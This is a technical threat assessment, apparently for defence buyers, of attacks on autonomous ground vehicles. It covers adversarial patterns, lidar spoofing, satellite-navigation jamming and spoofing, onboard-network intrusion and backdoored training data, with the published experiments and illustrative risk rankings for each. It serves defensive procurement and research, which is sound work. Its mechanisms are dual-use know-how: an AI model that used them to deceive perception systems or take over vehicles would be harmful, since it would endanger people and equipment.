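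The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, rated the threat lower. It found that existing research considered attacks that need unimpeded access to the model, and it judged these unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems with ordinary protections. It made exceptions for transfer attacks and for altering the surroundings, neither of which needs access to the model. The judgement seems right for software on a guarded network, but it is less convincing for the computer in a stranded vehicle that the enemy can reach.

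### What the published catalogues cover

The buyer can check the list against published catalogues to avoid missing an attack. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues reviewed 237 papers and arranged the attacks in three matrices.

The Life-cycle–Attack Matrix groups attacks by the stage of a model's life at which they occur. While developers gather data, an enemy can poison it or extract secrets from it. During training, an enemy can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave only when a certain pattern appears. If several vehicles train a shared model from their own experience, one of them can send it corrupt updates. Once the model is in use, an enemy can steal it through repeated queries or cause it to make errors with evasion attacks. Buyers will find the matrix mostly useful for assigning responsibility, since only the supplier can protect the data and the training.

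The Stack–Threat Matrix sorts threats by layer of the autonomy software. It places false lidar signals under perception, satellite-navigation spoofing under planning, and forged messages on the CAN bus, the network that connects a vehicle's electronic units, under control. It assigns each attack to a layer according to the attack's effect. Clothing that hides a pedestrian is a perception attack because the car fails to detect the person. A stop sign altered to read as a speed limit is a planning attack because the car still detects a sign but makes the wrong decision. This classification is more useful for predicting the damage than for finding the fault. In the example vehicle, a false satellite position corrupts localisation, which has no row in the matrix, so an engineer who followed the matrix and checked the planner would find no fault there.

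The Exposure–Impact Matrix connects weaknesses of machine learning to operational consequences. Models need a lot of data, which an enemy can poison to misguide the vehicle. They react to small changes in their inputs, so evasion attacks can cause crashes and casualties. They also resemble one another, so an attack on one can spread to many platforms.

The risk annex to the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) gives the damage, the qualities to measure and some countermeasures for each risk. It covers evasion, poisoning and what it calls oracle attacks, in which an enemy queries a model to learn about it or replaces it. The annex lists specifying a threat model as a countermeasure but does not explain how to do it.

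A buyer who copied the annex would exclude a camouflage net over a ditch from evasion, because the annex describes evasion as small changes that look normal to a human. The buyer would also leave robustness out of the qualities to measure for evasion, because the annex lists explainability and reliability there and puts robustness under oracle attacks.

NIST defines its terms the most carefully of the three. It groups attacks by whether they aim to deny the use of a system, make it produce wrong results, or extract private information from it. It then lists six capabilities an attacker may need, including control of the training data, control of the source code and the ability to query the model. It leaves conventional cyber attacks to other documents.

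| Threat | Lopez Pellicer and colleagues | European Defence Agency annex | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite-navigation jamming | No entry | No entry | Outside its scope |
| Satellite-navigation spoofing | Planning layer | No entry | Outside its scope |
| Dazzling or false returns to cameras and lidar | Perception layer | Only if the change looks normal to a human | Evasion, where a learned model is the target |
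| Objects or markings that mislead the perception model | Perception or planning layer | Only if the change looks normal to a human | Evasion |
| Intrusion through the radio link or onboard network | Control layer, in part | No entry as an attack | Mostly left to cyber security |
| Tampered training data or updates | Data and training stages | Poisoning | Poisoning and supply chain attacks |

All three catalogues are about attacks on AI, and none has a category for satellite-navigation jamming, though it may be the most common threat on the list. They don't rank the threats either. The annex has no scores for likelihood or severity, and NIST declines to recommend how much risk to accept because that depends on the use.

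### What has disabled ground vehicles in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best available evidence for a ranking, although published accounts order the causes of loss only roughly. Drones rank first, since the Modern War Institute at West Point reports that Russian drones destroy most of the Ukrainian ground vehicles lost. Washington Monthly (2026), whose reporter spent a night in a strike unit's operations room, names mines and attack drones as the biggest dangers, and also lists mud, snow, craters, abandoned vehicles and the tangled fibre-optic cable that drones leave across the battlefield. That night a single drone destroyed three explosive-laden robots. The lead operator had backed away from a tree line, bunching the column together, and when the drone hit two of the robots, their explosion destroyed the third.

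RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) puts terrain first among the obstacles to robots in infantry combat. Lost links are another obstacle. Small Wars Journal (2025) found that ground robots with analogue radios are highly susceptible to jamming. The Modern War Institute notes that Ukrainian forces also interfere with their own signals, so an operator whose screen freezes may not know which side is responsible.

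Survival rates vary widely. The strike unit told Washington Monthly that 75% of its vehicles reach their targets and complete the mission. According to The Insider's *Robots in arms*, a supply vehicle near Pokrovsk lasted two sorties on average, which implies a loss on about half of sorties if the risk is the same each time. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the strike unit sends some robots on one-way attacks, where reaching the target counts as success but also destroys the robot.

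Totals are even less reliable. According to The Insider, two websites that count losses from photographs and videos had recorded the loss of 207 Ukrainian and 71 Russian ground robots by 1 April 2026. In November, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) compared that figure with the Ukrainian General Staff's tally of 3,213 since 2022. Losses in one year cannot exceed losses in the whole war, so the two official figures must count different things, perhaps hits in one case and confirmed kills in the other. A buyer can use these numbers to rank drones above mud as a threat, but not to set a failure rate in a contract.

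### How fast each side changes its methods

Drone battalions in Ukrainian brigades have workshops of ten to twelve people. The Modern War Institute describes them changing radio frequencies and software settings in real time when new Russian jamming appears, without asking a distant depot. Larger changes have also come in response to jamming. After Ukraine learned to block the control and video signals of radio-guided drones, it faced drones that trail a glass fibre and have no radio link to jam. Both armies now use them, according to Euromaidan Press' *Armor can barely reach Ukraine’s front now*.

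A robot can also lose its link for reasons other than jamming. Russian units relied on Starlink satellite terminals until February 2026, when unregistered terminals in Ukraine stopped working. The Insider reports that most units went back to radio and that their robots regularly lost the signal in low ground. The units tried relay stations, escort drones and fibre-optic cable, and in some cases the operator had to stay close to the robot, which defeats the purpose of operating it remotely.

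If a vehicle takes two years to buy, many such changes will happen before it is delivered, so a clause that names one jamming frequency or one decoy pattern will probably be out of date by then. It is safer to specify the type of attack and the enemy's resources, and to set a date for reviewing both.

### How much attacks on the model matter

It is reasonable to argue from the Ukrainian record that attacks on the perception model hardly matter. Washington Monthly's list of hazards does not include deception of that model. An enemy who can hit a vehicle with a drone does not need to study its software, and money spent hardening the model cannot be spent on armour or a better radio. The National Academies also warned that an enemy's ability to attack ordinary software and networks may be a larger risk than the new attacks on AI.

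But most of these vehicles had a human driver, so they had no driving model to attack. The lack of such attacks is therefore little evidence about vehicles that do have one. Even when software is driving, a vehicle lost because the software misidentified a disguised ditch would probably be recorded as lost to terrain.

The opposing argument is that jamming encourages developers to make vehicles autonomous, and that autonomy makes sensor attacks a greater threat. Institute for the Study of War (2025) researchers expected AI to be able to remove a drone's need for a link to an operator, but only after expensive development and long testing. The Snake Island Institute, writing about aerial drones, calls autonomous tracking one of the most sought-after capabilities because it withstands electronic warfare, but describes the results so far as mixed. The Lowy Institute reports that developers are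 working on autonomous navigation for Ukrainian ground vehicles. Once a vehicle no longer needs the link, the enemy gains nothing by jamming it and has a reason to attack the sensors instead. With no operator watching, a mistake that an operator would have caught can end the mission.

Each argument seems right about a different vehicle. Explosives will remain the simplest way to stop the supply vehicle, however well it drives, and attacks on its model will matter mainly when they are as cheap as a net. A drone can destroy the armed variant but cannot make it fire on the wrong people. To do that, an enemy has to deceive the software or the operator, or take control of the vehicle.

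### Ranking six threats for the supply vehicle

The ranking leaves out mines and attack drones, which belong in the ordinary survivability requirements. It also leaves out jamming of the control link, because the buyer has already chosen what the vehicle does when the link fails. Each remaining threat $i$ gets a score

$$S_i = n_i\,s_i\,c_i$$

where $n_i$ is the number of attempts in 1,000 runs, $s_i$ the chance that an attempt succeeds and $c_i$ the number of vehicles lost per success. The score is the expected number of vehicles lost in 1,000 runs. All the figures are illustrative.

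| Threat | Attempts per 1,000 runs | Chance of success | Vehicles lost per success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite-navigation jamming | 400 | 10% | 0.5 | 20 |
| Satellite-navigation spoofing | 50 | 30% | 1 | 15 |
| Objects or markings that mislead the perception model | 40 | 50% | 0.5 | 10 |
| Dazzling or false returns to cameras and lidar | 20 | 40% | 0.5 | 4 |
| Intrusion through the radio link or onboard network | 2 | 50% | 3 | 3 |
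| Tampered training data or updates | 0.1 | 50% | 20 | 1 |

Jamming ranks first because one transmitter affects every receiver in the area and its crew don't need to know anything about the vehicle. Most jamming attempts fail because the vehicle can still locate itself by matching its lidar scans against a map. Spoofing takes more skill, but a vehicle that trusts a false position may drive itself to the enemy. Objects and markings include camouflage nets, which anyone can hang. Dazzling needs equipment with a clear view of a moving vehicle. Intruders are rare but may reach several vehicles at once, and one tampered update can reach the whole fleet.

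The numbers of attempts are the least reliable figures in the table. The Ukrainian accounts of jamming concern control links rather than satellite navigation, so even the number in the top row is a judgement. Trials can measure an attack's chance of success, but estimating the number of attempts requires intelligence about the enemy. If these guesses could be wrong by a factor of ten, the order of the top three threats means very little, though the gap between jamming and tampering is less likely to disappear.

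The enemy also chooses how often to attempt each attack. If it learned that nets work half the time and hung them on 200 runs in 1,000, the score for objects and markings would rise from 10 to 50 and become the highest in the table. A buyer should therefore be wary of any attack that is likely to succeed and cheap to carry out, whatever its current score.

### How the ranking changes for the armed variant

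Counting lost vehicles is not enough for the armed variant. Suppose that it is in a mode where the software selects and fires while an operator can intervene, and that the buyer counts one wrongful engagement as equal to the loss of 100 vehicles. With attempts and chances of success unchanged, the illustrative scores become:

| Threat | Wrongful engagements per success | Wrongful engagements per 1,000 runs | Score |
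|---|---|---|---|
| Objects or markings that mislead the perception model | 0.05 | 1 | 110 |
| Intrusion through the radio link or onboard network | 0.5 | 0.5 | 53 |
| Tampered training data or updates | 8 | 0.4 | 41 |
| Satellite-navigation spoofing | 0.01 | 0.15 | 30 |
| Satellite-navigation jamming | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Dazzling or false returns to cameras and lidar | 0.01 | 0.08 | 12 |

Jamming falls from first to fifth, and tampering rises from last to third because a backdoor could make every gun in the fleet misidentify the same target. Many people will object to any exchange rate between lives and vehicles. Misleading objects rank first at any rate above ten, not only at the 100 used here. A buyer who rejects any such rate can rank by the middle column instead, which gives the same first four threats.

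Armed robots also attract more conventional attacks. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* describes the 28 machines in the assault that Axe covered as carrying grenade launchers, anti-tank weapons and explosive charges. Russian drones defeated them with no reported deception of any software. Survivability therefore still deserves much of the armed variant's budget, even though it does not affect the scores above.

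The gun's mode changes the order again. If the operator must approve each shot and catches nine in ten of the mistakes that misleading objects cause, the score for misleading objects falls from 110 to 20. The score for intrusion may not fall, because an intruder could change the setting that requires approval. Intrusion moves to the top of the list in that mode.

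## Attacks on cameras, lidar and satellite navigation

The chances of success in the ranking are guesses, and experiments can replace some of them. However, most published experiments don't test whether an attack leads to the loss of a vehicle. They show that a detector misses an object or that software calculates a wrong position, but not whether a vehicle would have turned the wrong way.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones, and traced how each error would have to travel from the sensor to the wheels. An attacker usually has to produce a fairly exact error, make it appear close to the vehicle and sustain it over many successive readings, because tracking software smooths out brief faults. A false obstacle 60 m away would not make the example vehicle steer, because its planner looks only about 8 m ahead.

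Nearly all of this work concerns road cars. *Development of off-road autonomy for unmanned ground vehicles* describes a military vehicle, a Milrem Themis that FFI, the Norwegian defence research institute, has equipped to drive itself through fields and forests, but the tests measure how the vehicle copes with terrain. Apart from the AUKUS countries' trial of robotic vehicles, no published experiment seems to have attacked the sensors of a military vehicle while it drove itself off road. *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (2025), a survey of attacks on autonomous navigation, also calls the research relatively limited.

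Attacks on lane detection, traffic-sign recognition and the prediction of other drivers' movements are mostly irrelevant off-road. Attacks on obstacle detection and localisation still apply, because an off-road vehicle needs both, but the tolerances differ. An error of one metre can put a car in the wrong lane. Off-road, the same error may not matter in open country but could destroy a vehicle on a cleared path through a minefield.

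### Printed patterns and altered objects

A perception model learns which colours and textures objects and surfaces usually have. An attacker exploits this by putting a texture where it does not belong. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, lists attacks that use patterns printed on clothing, textures projected onto traffic signs and patches disguised as road stains.

In a vehicle like AlphaTruck, the error would change the penalties that the planner uses to choose a route. If the model labels a patch of deep mud as gravel, the patch gets a low penalty and the planner routes the vehicle through it. A printed pattern cannot hide a ditch in the same way, because the lidar still measures the drop and the height map still adds a penalty.

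Lidar pulses reflect off tall grass much as they do off a solid obstacle, so a vehicle that avoided everything its lidar detected could hardly cross a meadow. Developers therefore have a reason to make the vehicle disregard lidar detections of anything the camera's perception model labels as grass. If the model mislabelled a log as grass, the vehicle would disregard that detection too and could drive into the log.

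For *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), researchers covered a 1:18 scale model car with film printed with an adversarial pattern and photographed it from various angles and distances and in different conditions. The pattern succeeded in 66%, 73% and 71% of cases against three groups of detectors. These rates were lower than in simulation, mainly because the simulated scenes did not match the real ones. In another test, a pattern designed for an SUV remained effective on a sports car and a minibus. The experiment measured only the detectors' output. The results matter more for the armed variant, whose gun software detects vehicles, than for driving.

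A detection rate of this kind does not translate directly into a chance of stopping the vehicle. Suppose, for illustration, that a pattern fools the detector in 70% of camera frames, independently each time, and that the vehicle collects ten frames before it has to act. If one correct detection is enough to make it stop, the pattern has to work in all ten frames:

$$0.7^{10}\approx 3\%$$

If the software instead needs correct detections in at least half of the frames, the pattern has to work in only six:

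$$\sum_{k=6}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.7^{k}\,0.3^{10-k}\approx 85\%$$

Successive frames look alike, so the real difference would be smaller. The buyer still needs to know how the software combines frames before using any success rate.

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), altered signs consistently misled a commercial car's sign-recognition system in real driving, although the researchers had no access to its model. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on a range of commercial systems. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions, but the overall success rate was much lower than expected. One likely reason is that many of these systems remember where they have detected a sign.

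Memory makes a sign harder to hide, because the attack has to work from the first moment the sign is visible. It presumably also makes a sign easier to fake, because a single false detection persists. The example vehicle's route has no signs, but a vehicle that maps the terrain as it drives has a similar memory. A log detected once at 15 m may stay on the map even if the camera misses it at 8 m.

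### Dazzling

Strong light, infrared light or a laser can distort a camera image or saturate it completely. The perception model may then miss objects or misjudge their distance, and the planner may brake the vehicle or let it drift.

Zhang and colleagues note that it is hard for the attacker to keep the light aimed at a small lens, and hard to obscure nearby objects because they fill more of the image. Both difficulties should help the example vehicle, since it moves and it makes its decisions at close range. Its lidar would also keep mapping the ground during the attack.

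The operator would be worse off, because someone who watches the same camera pictures as the software cannot take over properly once those pictures turn white. The vehicle would most probably halt, which is enough for an enemy with a drone nearby to attack it. The published work gives no success rate against a complete off-road vehicle, so the 40% in the ranking is a guess. AlphaTruck's trouble with direct sunlight at least confirms that camera saturation is realistic.

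### False and missing lidar points

A lidar can record a false distance if a stronger pulse from another laser reaches it in place of its own echo. An attacker can use this to add points that look like an obstacle, or to remove the points from a real one.

The most informative experiments are in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues. In the first, a person drove a car with a lidar on its roof along a flat, straight private road, four times at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h. A roadside laser device automatically aimed at the lidar from up to 110 m away and tried to hide a pedestrian standing beside the lane. At 60 km/h, the detector missed the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 m away, its braking distance at that speed. Earlier tests had not gone beyond 5 km/h or 15 m.

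The results at low speed and short range are closer to the example vehicle's situation but less clear. At 10 km/h and within 10 m, the attack succeeded 59% of the time, but the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time at that range even without an attack. Between 10 and 20 m, where the detector normally missed nothing, the attack succeeded 83% of the time at 10 km/h and 76% at 20 km/h. The example vehicle could therefore lose the early warning it would normally get before the 8 m mark.

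Because a person was driving, this experiment could not show a change of path. Sato and colleagues ran another at night on a private road, using a small self-driving vehicle controlled by Autoware, the open-source package that the dump truck study also used. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 m short of an inflatable car. Under attack, it drove into the inflatable car at 5 km/h. In a separate test at 15 km/h, the example vehicle's average speed, a false wall made it stop for as long as the attack lasted. They describe a single outcome for each attack, so there is no success rate to report.

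The detector in these driving tests grouped neighbouring lidar points into objects and did not use a learned model, so better training data would not have prevented the crash. The false wall also depended on an older lidar with a predictable scan pattern, and the attack fails against newer lidars that vary their timing.

Rough ground would probably make the attack harder. The aiming system turned only from side to side and relied on the lidar staying at a known height, whereas a vehicle crossing ruts pitches up and down. Sato and colleagues expect vertical tracking to be manageable at low speed, so the buyer should not rely on rough ground for protection.

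Off road, much also depends on how the planner treats missing data. An attacker who removes every lidar point from a patch of ground leaves a gap in the height map. If the planner treats gaps as passable, the vehicle may drive into a hidden hazard, whereas a planner that treats them as blocked will stop the vehicle or turn it away, which keeps the vehicle undamaged but leaves it exposed.

*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes how an attacker could use flat mirrors, rather than a laser, to redirect lidar pulses so that objects appear or vanish. The researchers checked the effect with real sensors, showed that it could trigger hazardous driving in Autoware, and tried different arrangements in a simulator. The infantry platoon in the threat model could use mirrors, but their effect depends on their angle to the vehicle, and the platoon cannot be sure exactly where the vehicle will pass.

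### Shifting the vehicle's own position

Lidar spoofing can also corrupt localisation. When the software compares successive scans, false points can make it calculate a movement that never happened. If the vehicle is on its route but its calculated position shifts two metres to the left, the controller steers it two metres to the right, off the route.

*SLAMSpoof* (2025) assumes a robot that follows a fixed route and locates itself by lidar alone. The attacker knows the route, recognises the type of lidar from its appearance and places a device at the roadside. The paper reports the first real-world attack of this kind on a robot travelling a long distance. An attacker could also learn a supply vehicle's route if the vehicle repeats it, but the example vehicle does not rely on lidar alone.

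*D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) tested an attack on a sensor rig that combined a lidar with a motion sensor, as AlphaTruck does. The attack had a success rate of nearly 100% against three localisation programs. The researchers recorded the sensor data and compared the tracks the programs calculated with and without the attack. The rig did not steer itself, so the experiment could not measure how far a vehicle would have strayed before some other check stopped it.

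This result matters for the ranking because the 10% chance of success for satellite-navigation jamming assumes that the vehicle can fall back on matching lidar scans. An enemy who jammed satellite navigation and attacked the lidar at the same time could remove that fallback, but would need a laser device close to the route as well as a jammer. An enemy with a clear line of sight from 100 m can usually shoot the vehicle instead, so the combined attack makes more sense for capturing it than for destroying it.

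### Jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation

Satellite signals are very weak when they reach the ground. Jamming overwhelms them with noise, and spoofing replaces them with false signals that the receiver accepts as real. FFI's *Jamming* describes a third method, meaconing, in which the attacker receives real signals in one place and retransmits them elsewhere. Every receiver that accepts the retransmitted signals then calculates its own position as that of the attacker's receiving antenna.

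Jamming is already used in war, not just in laboratory tests. NATO (2026), in a request for information to industry, states that Russian jamming and spoofing effectively neutralise standard satellite navigation across the front lines in Ukraine and deep into the rear. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), a survey, explains that a false signal too weak to take over the receiver still adds noise and makes the position less precise, much as jamming does. A unit may therefore record a failed spoofing attempt as jamming.

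How far a false position moves the vehicle depends on how the software weighs it against other sensors. In a simple scheme, the software combines the satellite position $x_s$ with the lidar-based position $x_l$:

$$\hat{x}=w\,x_s+(1-w)\,x_l,\qquad w=\frac{\sigma_l^2}{\sigma_l^2+\sigma_s^2}$$

Here $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_l$ are the software's estimates of the position error from the satellite receiver and the lidar. Suppose the spoofed position is 20 m from the truth, $\sigma_s$ is 2 m and $\sigma_l$ is 0.5 m. The weight $w$ is then about 6%, and the estimated position moves by 1.2 m. If the vehicle has just crossed a featureless field and $\sigma_l$ has risen to 5 m, $w$ rises to 86% and the estimated position moves by 17 m.

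Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this weakness. The attacker spoofs the satellite signal at moments when it can override better sensors, and so pushes a self-driving car off the road. They also note that spoofing is often accurate only to within metres, and that combining satellite navigation with other sensors reduces the effect of spoofing. On the example vehicle's route, spoofing would be more dangerous in an open field than in a village, where the lidar has walls to match.

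Navigation software can reject a sudden 20 m jump in position, so a careful attacker starts the false position at the true one and gradually moves it away. *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications* (2026), a study of connected road vehicles, notes that a standard catalogue of attacks rates this method as serious if it works but highly unlikely because of the knowledge and equipment it requires. The low likelihood rating is less reassuring in war, because electronic warfare units have the required knowledge and equipment.

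IABG (2025), a German engineering company, cites field experiments in which spoofed satellite navigation signals caused abrupt lane changes, unintended braking and navigation failures in cars that steer and brake themselves under a driver's supervision. The University of Texas and the University of the Bundeswehr Munich ran the experiments. A false position could also turn an off-road vehicle towards the wrong track.

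Norway runs outdoor jamming and spoofing trials called Jammertest. *Jammertest 2022* (2023), a report by the Norwegian communications authority (Nkom), lists defence organisations among the participants. At the first trial in 2021, testers jammed and spoofed three vehicles, and only one warned its driver. A missing warning is especially serious under supervised autonomy, because the operator has no reason to take over.

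Jamming can stop even a vehicle that does not navigate by satellite. CEPA reports from Ukraine that a Starlink terminal needs GPS to find its position before it can connect, so heavy jamming can cut the operator's link. On one casualty evacuation, a ground vehicle took two and a half hours to cover 1.7 km because the connection dropped every five metres. Trees also interfere with the link, so jamming may not have been the only cause.

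The example vehicle uses an ordinary radio, so it would avoid this problem. FFI's vehicle shows that a military machine can drive with onboard sensors and a local map, without precise satellite positioning. Such a vehicle would probably still need some way to determine its position to find a depot 10 km away. It could recognise places by camera, but *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (2025) describes attacks on that method as under-explored.

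### Attacks on combined sensors

Developers often point out that a vehicle with several sensors does not depend on any single one. If a laser removes an obstacle from the lidar data, the camera may still detect it. But of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation that Zhang and colleagues counted, researchers had evaluated only four against combined sensors. The published success rates may therefore be too high for a vehicle like the example, and there is little data to show by how much.

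Lopez Pellicer and colleagues warn that combining sensors can also amplify an error. Whether it does depends on which sensor the software relies on at that moment. Zhang and colleagues describe one attack that used a physical object to deceive camera and lidar together, and another that manipulated only the lidar but made its data dominate the combined result.

Detection can also fail when sensor data arrives late. Zhang and colleagues delayed the lidar stream in recorded road data by one second before a detector combined it with the camera images, and the detector missed a vehicle 10 m ahead. The example vehicle covers about 4 m in a second, half the distance in which it has to react. The test shows the effect of a delay, but the researchers did not attack a real sensor to cause one.

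A camouflage net over a ditch defeats the combination of camera, lidar and thermal imager with much less effort, because all three can measure the net correctly and give consistent readings. Another sensor helps only if it can detect the ditch through the net.

### The Marines and the cardboard box

*Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (Hauptman, 2023) retells the best-known example of a simple deception, from *Four Battlegrounds*, a book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad, as part of a programme called Squad X. The trial took place some time before the book appeared in February 2023.

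For six days, Marines walked around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh, they tried to reach the robot and touch it without being detected. Phil Root of DARPA told Scharre that all eight succeeded, according to Task & Purpose. Two somersaulted for 300 m, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. None of these looked like the walking people in the training data.

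All eight Marines got past the system, but eight is a small sample. If each had a 69% chance of success, all eight would still succeed about one time in 20. The attempts were also not independent, since some of the Marines worked in pairs. The result shows that the system was easy to evade, but not that disguises always work. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, and perception models have improved much since then.

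The Marines apparently needed no access to the software, but if the same people provided the training data and took the test, they had spent six days learning what the system was being trained to recognise. An enemy platoon watching a supply route would not have that advantage.

The National Academies point out that models cannot reliably detect when an input lies outside their training data, and that camouflage, concealment and deception remain possible even against a system with strong cyber defences. A newer model may have been trained on thousands of examples of people behind trees, but its developer still cannot list every way that soldiers might try to deceive it.

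### From the laboratory to the battlefield

Zhang and colleagues give good reasons not to assume that an attack with a high success rate in the laboratory will work as well at the front. Light, weather, sensor noise and viewing angle all change the attacker's carefully designed error, and the attacker rarely knows the vehicle's exact sensors and software. Fog, heavy rain and snow weaken lidar attacks, although they degrade the lidar as well.

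The experiments partly support this view.

| Experiment | Target | Attacker's access | Conditions and trials | Result | Did a vehicle's path change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues: hidden pedestrian | Car with a human driver, 10–60 km/h | Roadside laser; no knowledge of scan timing | Flat road, from 70 m; 24 runs | At least 96% at 60 km/h, down to 20 m | No |
| Sato and colleagues: hidden car | Self-driving vehicle, 5 km/h | Roadside laser; no knowledge of scan timing | Private road at night, from 40 m | Hit the inflatable car | Yes |
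| Sato and colleagues: false wall | Self-driving vehicle, 15 km/h | Roadside laser; exact knowledge of the scan pattern | Private road at night, from 40 m | Stopped during the attack | Yes |
| *D-SLAMSpoof* | Rig with lidar and motion sensor | Laser that tracks the lidar | Real surroundings; three localisation programs | Nearly 100% | No, only the calculated position |
| *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* | 1:18 scale model car | Pattern optimised on several models | Various angles, distances and conditions | 66–73% | No |
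| Texas and Munich, cited by IABG | Partly automated cars | False satellite signals | Field experiments | Lane changes, braking, navigation failures | Yes |
| DARPA trial with Marines | System for detecting people | Six days in front of the sensor | Approaches of up to 300 m; eight Marines | None detected | No, the test was of detection |

Jamming of satellite navigation has worked on the battlefield. Satellite navigation spoofing and lidar attacks have changed the paths of real vehicles outdoors, though those lidar tests were run at low speed on a flat road. Altered signs have misled a commercial car in real driving, but later tests show that this does not generalise well. There is no comparable evidence that dazzling or printed patterns have sent a complete off-road vehicle off course.

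Sato and colleagues built a device that could aim accurately at a moving vehicle, and found no clear loss of effectiveness in their lidar attacks as speed increased. Earlier lidar experiments used low speeds and short ranges because their equipment was limited, and better equipment overcame those limits. A buyer who dismisses an attack because it has worked only indoors may find that it works outdoors by the time the vehicle arrives two years later.

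Simple tricks depend much less on laboratory conditions. A printed pattern can fail because the sun is low or the vehicle approaches from the wrong side, but a net over a ditch works from most directions and in the rain. The 50% chance of success in the ranking combines nets with printed patterns, which should probably have separate rows. The buyer can measure the figure for nets in a few days of field tests, but a reliable figure for patterns would require tests on the supplier's own perception model in the light and terrain of the actual route.

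## Attacks through radio links, onboard networks and training data

An enemy who can change the vehicle's data or software does not have to deceive its sensors. A false braking command stops the vehicle even if the cameras and lidar work perfectly. The example vehicle offers six ways in:

- *Control link*: the enemy sends commands over the radio, or alters the operator's commands on the way.
- *Onboard network*: a component that the enemy controls sends false messages to the motors, brakes or computers.
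- *Maintenance ports*: someone with access to the parked vehicle plugs into the sockets that technicians use to find faults and load software.
- *Suppliers' software*: the developer builds in a driver, library or simulator that somebody has already tampered with.
- *Model updates*: the enemy replaces a new version of the perception model before it reaches the fleet.
- *Training data*: the enemy alters the images or labels from which the supplier trains the model.

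An enemy usually has to get near a vehicle to use its radio link, onboard network or ports, but can tamper with a supplier in another country months before the first delivery.

### The Norwegian experiment

In *Towards data-driven autonomous cyber defence for military unmanned vehicles*, Kaasen, Grov and colleagues (2022) attacked the onboard network of Tor, a tracked Milrem Themis that FFI uses for experiments in autonomous driving. They assumed that the enemy already controlled one component, perhaps because somebody had tampered with it before delivery. Defences at the edge of the network do little against an attack from inside it.

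Tor has two main computers. One runs the manufacturer's software and controls the motors and brakes. Only the manufacturer, Milrem, can configure it. The other runs the sensor drivers and autonomy software and passes driving commands to the first. The two computers communicate through the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used set of open-source robot software. A component publishes messages on a named topic, such as one for the brakes, and every component that subscribes to the topic receives them. Subscribers on Tor treated false messages as real.

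The researchers listed 16 attacks. They tried five in a simulator first, because some could break the vehicle, and then repeated them on Tor from a separate computer connected to its internal network.

| Attack | Effect on Tor | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Flood of meaningless network traffic | The operator's video froze on the last frame and status data stopped arriving | The connection returned when the flood ended, but side effects made a restart necessary |
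| Flood of ROS messages to the lights | The lights went on and off; no loss of control | No lasting effect |
| False generator messages, 10 a second | The generator shut down, restarted and shut down again, repeatedly | The researchers stopped before it suffered damage |
| False emergency stop, about 11 a second | Tor stopped at once | Driving resumed only after a specific command |
| False brake messages, 50 a second | Tor stopped at once | The same method could also release the brakes |

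A flood of 1 megabyte a second raised the video delay to only about 8 milliseconds, but at 18 megabytes a second the delay reached 1.7 seconds and the connection failed. The example vehicle travels about 7 m in 1.7 seconds, nearly the whole distance in which it has to react to a ditch. A frozen picture can also look like a normal view of an empty track, so the operator may not realise that anything is wrong.

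Some of Milrem's safety mechanisms worked. When the brakes were on, the software ignored driving commands, so the motors did not strain against the brakes. Releasing the brakes is more worrying because it could let the vehicle move uncontrollably. The experiment involved no weapon, but FFI's *The European Defence Agency tested unmanned combat vehicles in Norway* describes a 2026 demonstration of the same vehicle type, the Themis, with a remote weapon station.

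### How well the recorded data supported detection

During the attacks, Kaasen and colleagues recorded the internal network traffic and labelled about 317,000 packets, the small units in which a network carries data, as malicious and about 18,000 as legitimate. A simple classifier, trained on 70% of the packets and tested on the rest, missed fewer than 1% of the malicious packets and wrongly flagged about 5% of the legitimate ones. Detectors trained only on legitimate traffic to recognise packets travelling between unexpected components reached 99% accuracy.

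These figures are less impressive than they look because about 95% of the recorded packets were malicious, so a program that labelled every packet malicious would have been 95% accurate. In service, nearly all packets are legitimate. If the example vehicle's network carried 100 legitimate packets a second (an illustrative figure), it would carry 240,000 on a 40-minute journey, and a 5% error rate would produce 12,000 false alarms. The researchers presented the detectors only as a sign that the approach is feasible, and expected more realistic traffic to weaken the results considerably.

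The other main limitation is that security features in Tor's version of ROS were switched off. These features check the identity of components, restrict which ones may publish on a topic and encrypt messages. The researchers wanted to switch them on but lacked the necessary access to Milrem's software. They expected most of the attacks to work anyway, because a compromised component already holds valid keys, but could not test this. A buyer can avoid this problem by requiring in the contract that the independent tester gets that access.

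Once an attack has been detected, the vehicle also needs a way to respond. It could ignore certain messages, switch off a sensor, abandon the mission or carry on. Kaasen and colleagues expected this choice to be the hardest part of an automatic defence. *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles* (Madsen, Grov and colleagues, 2024) describes later work in which FFI researchers explored training software to make the choice. A false alarm matters much more once software can stop the vehicle in response.

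### Intercepted commands on a military robot

In a man-in-the-middle attack, the attacker gets between two parties and reads, blocks or changes what they send each other. In *Trusted Operations of a Military Ground Robot*, Santoso and Finn tested a detector for such attacks on the GVR-BOT, a small research robot that the US Army developed as a replica of a military one. The GVR-BOT uses the first version of ROS, which neither encrypts messages nor properly checks their origin.

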